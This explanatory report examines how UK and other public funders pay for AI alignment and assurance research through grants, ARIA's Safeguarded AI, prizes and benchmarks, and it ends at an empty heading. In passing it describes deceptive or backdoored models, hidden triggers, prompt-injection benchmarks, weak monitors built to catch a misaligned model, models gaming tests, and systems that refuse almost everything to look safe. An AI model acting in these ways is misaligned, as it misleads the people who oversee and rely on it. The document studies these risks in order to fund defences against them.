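
### The Alignment Project

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. With 60 projects funded, about one in 13 applications succeeded, and the average award works out at roughly £450,000.

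Besides cash, the project offers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and private investors were to back commercial work on alignment, according to *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and to come from a team that could deliver them. For innovation, AISI asked for work that went beyond incremental improvements, and DASA told its applicants almost exactly the same thing. A proposal to run established tests thousands of times on each new model would probably have failed this criterion, although a cautious buyer might want those tests more than a new idea. AISI does a lot of testing itself, so this gap in the grants may not matter much.

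AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping improve the proposal. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed it. This takes far more staff time than an ordinary grant competition, but it helps experts in cryptography or economics who know very little about AI safety.

AISI pays monthly in arrears, after researchers submit reports on their milestones. In Manso's model, the best funding for new methods tolerates early failure. A milestone report can describe something that did not work, so whether AISI's scheme tolerates failure depends largely on how strictly the sponsors read the reports. Payment in arrears is easier for a university than for a small non-profit, although AISI may pay one instalment in advance in exceptional cases.

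### What the research agenda asks for

AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, which researchers call control. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions.

The agenda divides these goals into questions for different disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists cryptography, computational complexity and game theory near the top, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), benchmark design and experiments further down.

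Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, argue for provable guarantees in statements published by AISI. Lincoln's reason is that a solution has to withstand "optimization pressure". Training pushes a model towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that passes a test without meeting the test's purpose. A valid proof rules out such behaviour as long as its assumptions hold.

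AISI picked three of the 60 projects to show their range. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

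In the second project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour should change if its designers can make it forget things, something employers and regulators can never do to people.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are working on a training algorithm meant to reach solutions with known probabilities. Current algorithms can produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The team will test the method at a meaningful scale and check whether it can steer training away from misaligned solutions. More predictable training could also make models more capable, so safety and capability may support each other here.

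### Money from the companies

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK's AI alignment project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back it. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone, and that the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions.

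This partly addresses the spillover problem by letting companies share the cost of methods they could all use. A public body is a convenient organiser because it does not compete with them.

The arrangement also gives companies some influence over what the fund supports, because the guidance allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A company might prefer research that would also improve its products, like much of the safety research the companies publish themselves. Outsiders would need to see the funders' scores to know whether this happened.

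### The second round

In February 2026 AISI said that applications for a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants.

AISI has not explained the change on the project's site. Possible reasons are money and staff time. According to the site, the first round awarded over £27 million, which is about the whole fund, so a second round would have needed new contributions. AISI's researchers also had to help with 101 full applications and now have to follow 60 projects.

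Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI's technical staff are its most critical asset and that it should avoid overstretching them, for example by becoming a research funder. They want it to help British assurance firms instead, by maintaining its free testing software and setting requirements that an accreditation body could use to certify those firms. That would help buyers, who Karner and colleagues found struggle to tell a thorough assessment from a poor one. But certified firms would still need methods that work, and someone would have to fund the development of those methods.

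Uncertainty about future grants can also lead researchers to leave the field before their work shows results. In Azoulay and colleagues' study of life scientists, the benefits of patient funding appeared only after four or five years. A cryptographer who moved into alignment for one grant may return to cryptography when it ends if there is no sign of another.

### Systemic safety grants

AISI's first grant scheme was for systemic safety, which covers the hospitals, banks, workplaces and other systems that use AI, as well as the models themselves. The government announced the scheme in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects it funded, each for 12 months and up to £200,000. These grants total at most £4 million, less than half the announced sum. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* had described the first awards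 as "exploratory or proof-of-concept", with larger ones to follow.

More than 150 outside reviewers shortlisted the applications. An expert panel then judged their merit and likely impact, and AISI made the final choice.

Several of the projects resemble safety engineering in other industries. Carl Macrae, at Nottingham, is developing ways to investigate AI accidents and learn from them. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard environments. A regulator that takes part in the research can use the results when it later decides what evidence to demand, so the work has a ready user, which most grant-funded research lacks.

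Researchers can map a risk or build a first version of a tool in 12 months, but they need longer to find out whether their work leads to fewer accidents.

The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers grants of similar size for more technical questions, such as how to protect AI systems from manipulation. According to AISI's *Grants*, it pays in the same way as the Alignment Project and is meant for research that would not happen without its money.

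### ARIA's original plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 to produce mathematical guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's revised thesis, explains the original plan and what replaced it.

The plan relied on a "gatekeeper". People would first write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must not happen to it. An AI system would then design a controller for the grid and produce a proof that the controller met the specification within the model. A simple, trusted program would check the proof, and the controller would be used only if the proof passed, so nobody would have to trust the AI that designed it.

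ARIA's programme had three parts. Mathematicians would create the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs. A new machine-learning team would build AI that could use these languages. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

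### How a proof can replace trials

The proofs are often certificates, mathematical objects that establish a property and that a computer can check fairly easily. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads one of the programme's theory projects, on supermartingale certificates, which suit systems that behave partly at random.

Suppose a robot starts six steps from the edge of a roof. Each time it moves, it goes one step away from the edge with probability 0.9 and one step towards it with probability 0.1. Give every position a score of (1/9)ˣ, where x is the number of steps to the edge. The score is 1 at the edge and shrinks as the robot moves away. The average score after the next move is

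0.9 × (1/9)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/9)ˣ

which is the same as the score now. If a score is never negative and never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is no greater than its starting value. Here the starting value is (1/9)⁶, so the robot's chance of ever reaching the edge is at most 1 in 531,441. By the rule of three, testers would need about 1.6 million clean trials to support the same bound with 95% confidence.

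Finding a suitable score for a real system is the hard part. Researchers can train a neural network to generate a candidate, and a wrong candidate does no harm because the checker will reject it.

A valid proof applies to the real robot only if the model is accurate. If the real robot moves towards the edge 20% of the time, the same method gives a bound of (1/4)⁶, or 1 in 4,096, which is about 130 times higher. Ammann writes that as AI takes over writing proofs, people will most need to examine the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore pays for tools that help people find errors in them, and another part pays social scientists to study who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

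### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA had set aside £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for the machine-learning part, and planned to give it all to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says a first phase funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He had already told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer had suggested stopping the competition immediately.

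The £18 million went to the mathematical tools. ARIA now wanted these to cover software, hardware and multi-agent AI systems as well as physical machinery. It later narrowed the applications part to focus initially on cybersecurity.

If ARIA had instead promised the £18 million as a prize to the first team to build such an AI, it would have had to break its promise or pay for something companies were about to produce anyway. ARIA's flexibility had a downside for the teams, who had presumably written most of their proposals by then.

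### A pull towards demonstration?

Some of ARIA's reasons suggest a pull towards quick, visible results. Dalrymple said society would feel the effects of AI sooner than he had expected, so the programme had to make a difference sooner. He also said that information technology gives faster feedback than other fields. Ammann defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" before the programme ends in 2027.

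ARIA also deliberately puts its directors under time pressure. They usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says they have a fixed window to shape a programme and demonstrate progress. This gives a director more reason to choose a firewall that can be finished in a year than a model of the national grid that might take ten.

However, the original plan also relied on applications to demonstrate that the gatekeeper worked in practice. The prediction behind the pivot looks right as well. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job that would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. AI can also now write much of the kind of proof that took the seL4 team years. Spending £18 million on a specialised team to reach that point would probably have been a waste.

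Ammann gives a second reason that has little to do with technical progress. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. This changed the safety property the money bought. The original programme aimed to guarantee what an AI system's output would do once in use. A verified firewall protects a power station from attackers, including those who use AI, but it does not guarantee how an AI system the station's owner installs will behave.

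The programme still asks for proofs rather than demonstrations, but it has moved towards properties that engineers already know how to specify. Some theory projects still deal with AI agents and neural networks, and Ammann hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

The new plan also relies more on AI companies. Dalrymple expects them to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that is harder to cheat than a set of tests. This training would make the tools more useful and the models more capable. Ammann accepts that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable those models are.

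### Proofs in eight-week sprints

ARIA's current call for proposals closely follows HACMS, the DARPA programme once led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive. "Blue teams" build software components for real use, with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a central red team attacks the results. Each team has to state which attackers it has considered and what it has assumed.

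The main difference is speed. HACMS teams had 18 months before each round of attacks, while ARIA's teams work in eight-week sprints and use AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too long. Short cycles should expose bad assumptions early, but they could also lead teams to choose properties that they can prove in eight weeks.

ARIA also judges applicants on whether they can get their software into use. HACMS struggled to do this because few military buyers asked for proofs. Choosing teams that want to sell or spin out their work gives the software a sponsor after 2027, but cannot create customers for it.

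### Canada and the United States

Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme funded four Canadian researchers whom the Alignment Project selected. A small institute can avoid the cost of running a competition this way, but it has less control over the research agenda.

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million grant programme funded partly by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The agency requested foundational research on systems that learn from data and whose safety can be ensured with high confidence. That is close to the definition of assurance, and it shows that a government can explicitly request assurance through an ordinary grant programme.

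### Britain's new money

In October 2026 the British government announced a package that includes an extra £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). This is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. It could pay for further grants, but AISI will also have to fund its own testing from the same money.

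The package also includes £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks. Of this, £25 million is for a challenge fund open to AI and cybersecurity firms. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also lists a £15 million AI challenge prize. The government's 2025 plan for the assurance industry includes a separate £11 million fund meant to develop new assurance technology. Whether the challenge fund and the prize buy any assurance will depend on their rules.

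### What the funded projects promise

The next table sorts 41 projects by what each seems mainly meant to deliver. It covers AISI's three examples from the Alignment Project, all 20 systemic safety grants, and 18 theory projects from ARIA's *Funded projects*.

| Projects | Demonstration | Tool or method | Theorem or theory | Assurance case | Study or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project examples (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
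| Systemic safety grants (20) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Safeguarded AI theory (18) | 0 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (41) | 1 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Most of this sorting relies on titles and short summaries, and another reader might easily classify several projects differently. For example, "The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents: Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification" counts as a method here but could produce evidence for an assurance case. The sample also leans towards theory, because ARIA chose the 18 projects to supply it. AISI's three examples are too few to represent the other 57.

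Only one project, the Scientist AI system, mainly promises a demonstration. We would expect this if grants and managed programmes put less pressure on researchers to show a working system than prizes and accelerators do.

Assurance cases are absent because most academics have neither a system to deploy nor a customer for one. They can supply theorems, tests and tools, but a developer or buyer has to assemble these into an assurance case. ARIA's cybersecurity teams come closest to producing one, since each has to deliver a specific component, proofs of its properties and a list of assumptions.

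### What experts would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security on two questions. The first was whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and the second was whether an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. Each answer was scored from 1 to 5, and an area's "promise" is the product of its two average scores.

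| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

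Six of the ten most promising areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, and the experts generally ranked practical testing and monitoring above theory. They also ranked research on how AI agents interact highly.

The exact order means very little, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and each rated only the areas they knew. The top-ranked area received three ratings for importance and four for tractability. Agent monitoring has the firmest support of the five, with nine ratings on each measure. The answers also date from early 2025, when AI agents were far less capable.

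Because the second question asks about measurable progress within two years, it also favours tests, which produce numbers quickly, over theory that may take ten years to become useful. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put slower research at a disadvantage. A funder who followed the ranking closely would repeat the multitask problem across a whole field.

The ranking seems to conflict with the theoretical emphasis of the Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI, but the government also pays AISI's own staff to test models for dangerous capabilities. It may be sensible to do the urgent testing in-house and pay outsiders for theory. At least three of the systemic safety grants also study how AI agents interact.

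The survey's most useful result for governments may be its list of eight areas that experts considered highly important but unlikely to make much progress with $10 million over two years. Some involve security engineering, such as protecting the files that contain a trained model. Others involve understanding how a model reasons and drawing out what it has learned, which researchers would probably need to do to detect hidden aims. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. An Alignment Project grant is at most £1 million, far less than the $10 million that the experts thought too little. Safeguarded AI has a large enough budget but spends it mainly on formal verification. The survey does not show directly which areas are underfunded, because it did not compare the experts' ratings with existing spending.

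## Can a prize or contract be written to pay for assurance?

The sponsor of Britain's planned £15 million AI prize could require assurance in several ways. It could pay for proofs, successful attacks, results on hidden tests, or a record of safe use. It could also promise in advance to buy a safe product, or let experts decide who wins. Each method lets the sponsor check some kinds of evidence but also gives entrants a different way to collect the money without making anything safer.

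### Prizes for proofs

A prize for machine-checked proofs is easy to judge. The sponsor publishes a specification, a team submits a program with a proof that the program meets it, and an automated checker accepts or rejects the proof. The checker is a small, verified piece of code, so it is almost impossible to get an invalid proof past it (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*), and losing teams would have little to dispute.

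Teams can still exploit a weak specification. Suppose a sponsor wants a program that sorts names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a team could validly prove that it does. The sponsor also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

A team could also hide a convenient assumption in the proof, or define a term so that the theorem means less than it seems to. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about proofs in the Lean programming language, warns that newcomers may not know the pitfalls of trusting an AI-written proof once it compiles. The writer's project keeps specifications in a separate directory. A sponsor could go further by writing the specification and listing the allowed assumptions itself.

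### Rewards for breaking an entry

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a team could lose points because of a rival's crash input. A sponsor can also pay attackers directly. In 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specified ways. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes, for $171,800 in prizes. At less than $3 in prizes per success, this was a cheap way to find faults.

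About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. The models would fail at a different rate in ordinary use, because attackers choose their inputs and can repeat a successful attack with small changes.

A lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of safety if the reward is too small to attract real effort. If finding a fault takes an expert two months, for example, a £1,000 reward will attract few serious attempts.

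Builders can cheat by making a system that refuses almost every request, so the rules also need a test of usefulness. Attackers may keep their best methods for a contest with a larger prize. If the reward for breaking a system is larger than the builder's penalty, the builder can plant a fault, tell a friend where it is, and share the profit.

Human attackers also become expensive when a sponsor needs many of them. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) gives this as the reason Amazon's contest between ten funded university teams focused on automated attacks.

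### Hidden tests

Teams competing for the Netflix Prize predicted how users would rate films, and Netflix measured their errors on a test set. According to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay that argues for much larger prizes, three teams combined and won the $1 million after three years. A sponsor could test safety similarly, using cases that entrants have never seen.

Keeping the test cases secret makes it harder to tune a system to them, but teams learn something about the cases each time they see a score. Luck also matters when many teams enter. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 hidden cases without a failure. If 20 teams enter such systems, and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The sponsor can reduce this risk by testing the apparent winner on new cases before paying.

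A hidden test also needs a sensible scoring rule. R-Judge is a benchmark, or standard test, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. It uses a score called F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are right (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model catches (recall). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

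F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that this program would beat five of the 21 AI models with valid results. o3-mini, the best model at recognising safe records, scored only 0.702. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would fix the problem, because the program would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Payment after a period without failure

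A buyer can also withhold part of the price until a system has a good record in use. Suppose an agency buys a system for £10 million and holds back £3 million until it has 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 uses. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 uses without a failure, or 300 days if staff use the system 100 times a day.

The supplier's chance of collecting the money is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰, where p is the system's true failure rate.

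| True failure rate | Chance of 30,000 uses without a failure | Average payment from the £3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | £0.15 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | £2.22 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | £2.91 million |

A supplier whose system fails once in 10,000 uses would gain about £2.1 million on average by cutting the rate to one in 100,000. That is a strong incentive to do the safety work, and the agency does not have to know what that work is. The next tenfold improvement is worth only about £0.7 million.

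The rule can deny payment to good suppliers. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a tenth of the failure rate the agency allows, yet its maker loses the £3 million about a quarter of the time. The agency could allow one failure and extend the period to about 47,400 uses, or 474 days. This would give the same confidence and raise that supplier's chance of payment to 92%.

Rare failures are a much bigger problem. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take this agency 82 years. Software with millions of users could collect enough uses in a day, but all those users would be exposed to any fault during the trial. The supplier also can't lose more than the £3 million under this rule, however much harm a failure does.

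With £3 million at stake, both sides have reasons to argue about what counts as a failure, so an independent investigator should decide. Staff might use the system only for easy cases. If an update restarts the count, the supplier has a reason to delay updates, including security fixes. A model with hidden aims could behave well for 300 days only because it had no good opportunity to misbehave.

### Promising to buy in advance

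In an advance market commitment, a sponsor promises to buy a set amount of a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a specification. Donors used a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines. *Pulling on AI safety with money* cites a rough estimate, made with Claude, that planning that commitment cost $1 million to $2 million, and suggests that a large AI safety prize would deserve similarly careful planning.

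This design creates the demand that HACMS lacked. A firm that knows somebody will buy verified software can raise money to write it. But the sponsor still has to decide whether the product is good enough. Medical regulators already had ways of judging vaccines, while a sponsor of AI assurance might have to develop its acceptance test first. Suppliers would then aim to pass that test at the lowest cost.

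Advance commitments also suit products that firms can sell by the unit. The inventor of a new testing method might have little to sell, because others can benefit from the method without paying for it, so a grant or a cash prize would pay for that work more directly.

### Expert panels

Experts can weigh evidence that no automatic scorer can handle, such as whether an assurance case has overlooked a hazard. But entrants may learn what the judges like and write to please them. A panel can also disagree with the published rules. According to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, the XPRIZE organisation once withheld a grand prize after several contestants had met the objective criteria but failed the subjective judging. It had also changed the rules during the contest, and many teams dropped out.

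In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked briefly at the idea of a very large alignment prize. Its researcher was mildly in favour if the sponsor could find a question whose solution would come with clear evidence of success, but thought that finding one was the main obstacle. Entrants would need to know what a winning answer required, beyond persuading a particular group of researchers.

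### What SafeBench bought

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran SafeBench, a prize competition for better ways of measuring AI safety. It opened in March 2024 and closed to entries in February 2025. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and $250,000 in prizes, paid for by Schmidt Sciences. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how helpful it would be to make progress on it, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Entrants also had to separate safety clearly from capabilities, so that the prize would not encourage general advances in AI.

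| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Ability to complete 40 professional-level hacking tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether instructions hidden in data can hijack an AI agent |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant a hidden trigger in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether attacks on text models also work on models that read images |
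| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for telling deceptive models from aligned ones |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find and correct errors in biology lab protocols |

By the time the Center announced the winners in April 2025, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to test advanced models. That is quick adoption for a $50,000 prize. But the rules allowed any benchmark released after the competition opened, so some of the winning benchmarks might have been built without the prize.

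Four of the eight winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench and the Situational Awareness Dataset) mainly measure abilities that could be dangerous. Demonstrating such an ability is good evidence that a model has it. Poser deals with the harder problem of hidden aims. It contains 324 pairs of models, each with one aligned model and one trained to be deceptive, and researchers try to tell them apart by examining their internals. Success at detecting these planted aims would not provide assurance about ordinary models.

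### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Separating safety from capability has proved difficult. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models simply score better on safety benchmarks.

They tested 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models, and they used it as a capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and zero means no relationship.

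For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, and the two calibration rows use accuracy on a general knowledge test instead of the capability score.

| Benchmark or measure | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
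| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Brier score | Calibration | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

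Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to a model's capability or training compute. A prize for the best score on TruthfulQA would probably go to whoever had the most capable model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present capability gains as progress on safety. Grants have the same problem, because researchers can describe ordinary capability work as safety research to win them.

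The calibration results show how much the choice of score matters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. A third model that is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.10, far better than the calibrated model that is right 60% of the time. RMS calibration error avoids this problem by measuring only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

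If a benchmark measures something desirable and its scores correlate highly with model capability, more capable models will probably improve on it without extra funding. The property may still be important, but the case for public money is stronger where the correlation is low or negative, as with sycophancy. A low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

A sponsor can also control for capability by giving every team the same model and paying for the improvement in safety. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will control for capability voluntarily, because similar norms proved weak in the past. But a prize sponsor can require it in the rules and refuse to pay anyone who doesn't comply.

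### What later studies found

Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 newer models. Eighteen models completed three of the benchmarks, and their rankings differed on each. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models, had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

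AgentHarm's safety score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes and does not count refusals separately, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look safe. This could explain some of Llama's result. Incompetence raises the score here, which is the reverse of the problem with TruthfulQA.

Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Tests of similar behaviour were more closely correlated. After an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models resist attempts to obtain forbidden answers.

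*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks in predefined ways. For 79%, the main result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity.

Pass rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each situation occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. By their formula, it would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. A prize that paid for the average refusal rate would not reflect this difference, or which answers do more harm.

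Some evidence suggests that money aimed at safety can still improve it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training specifically for safety reduced vulnerability much more than general capability gains would predict.

### Which safety problems suit a prize?

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Oscar Delaney suggests that prizes might help under much the same conditions the economists gave, when it is hard to predict who will win and easy to verify a solution. Delaney adds that publicity can attract more effort than the money alone.

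Delaney thinks the most promising use is technology for verifying how people use computing power. One proposal is a device that would restrict a data centre to running existing AI models, so its owner could not train new ones. A sponsor could specify the cost and quality in detail, then offer a prize for a working prototype or promise to buy a set number. Delaney also suggests prizes for hardware security and cybersecurity.

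AI control is an intermediate case. A sponsor could ask teams to build a monitor from a weak model, and pay if the monitor catches a stronger, deliberately misaligned model often enough within a fixed computing budget. Solutions to some interpretability problems are also easy to check. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger in a model. But interpretability changes quickly, so a prize for one technique could soon be out of date.

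Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment well enough for a technical prize. A panel could award billions of dollars for "solving alignment", but progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single final prize would reward poorly. Delaney suggests reducing secrecy between teams by awarding smaller prizes along the way to those that publish what they learn.

A device that is easy to demonstrate may still be hard to assure. A test can show that a prototype blocks training, but a government relying on the device would need to know that a determined owner could not get around it. The sponsor would therefore also have to pay people to attack it.

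The replies to *AI safety prizes* were mostly about attracting entrants. One commenter, Austin, was enthusiastic about advance market commitments but thought that people overestimate how much a large sum matters. Organisers also have to seek out entrants and give them fast feedback. Austin suggested an annual award like a Nobel Prize, in which prestige would matter more than cash. Chris Leong replied that money can help create the prestige.

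One reader proposed paying for results long after the work. Once a year for ten years, a new jury would look back at the work done in a given year and award $10 million to the most useful contributions. Covering ten years of work this way would cost $1 billion. The delay would suit assurance because juries could see which methods had failed in use, but few researchers could wait ten years for income.

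A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* objected that many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and that where one exists, AI researchers may already be able to make progress by trial and error. That may leave few problems for which a prize is both possible and necessary. The essay's writer replied that AI does worst when the goal is explicit but nobody knows the method, which is where prizes should help most. That reply was plausible, but AI's recent successes with famous open problems in mathematics have weakened it.

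### AI makes proofs much cheaper

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. The CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), and seL4 took far longer. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

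Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had tests that feed huge numbers of varied inputs into the libraries and watch for crashes, so the researchers did not have to write a new specification for each library. They converted these tests into theorems stating that no input up to a certain size could cause a crash, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of errors the original tests had missed.

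This is a large step from demonstration to assurance, but the proofs apply only to 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

Computer-checked proofs in mathematics have also become faster to produce. A community effort to write one for Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024 and was expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, finished one in 11 days that contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

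Cheap proofs make proof prizes more practical, because a small team can now attempt work that once needed a large budget. Kleppmann and Ammann both expect specifications to become the hard part. A sponsor could therefore spend the prize money on specifications, paying people to write them and then rewarding anyone who finds a program that meets one but plainly does the wrong thing.

### What still has no specification

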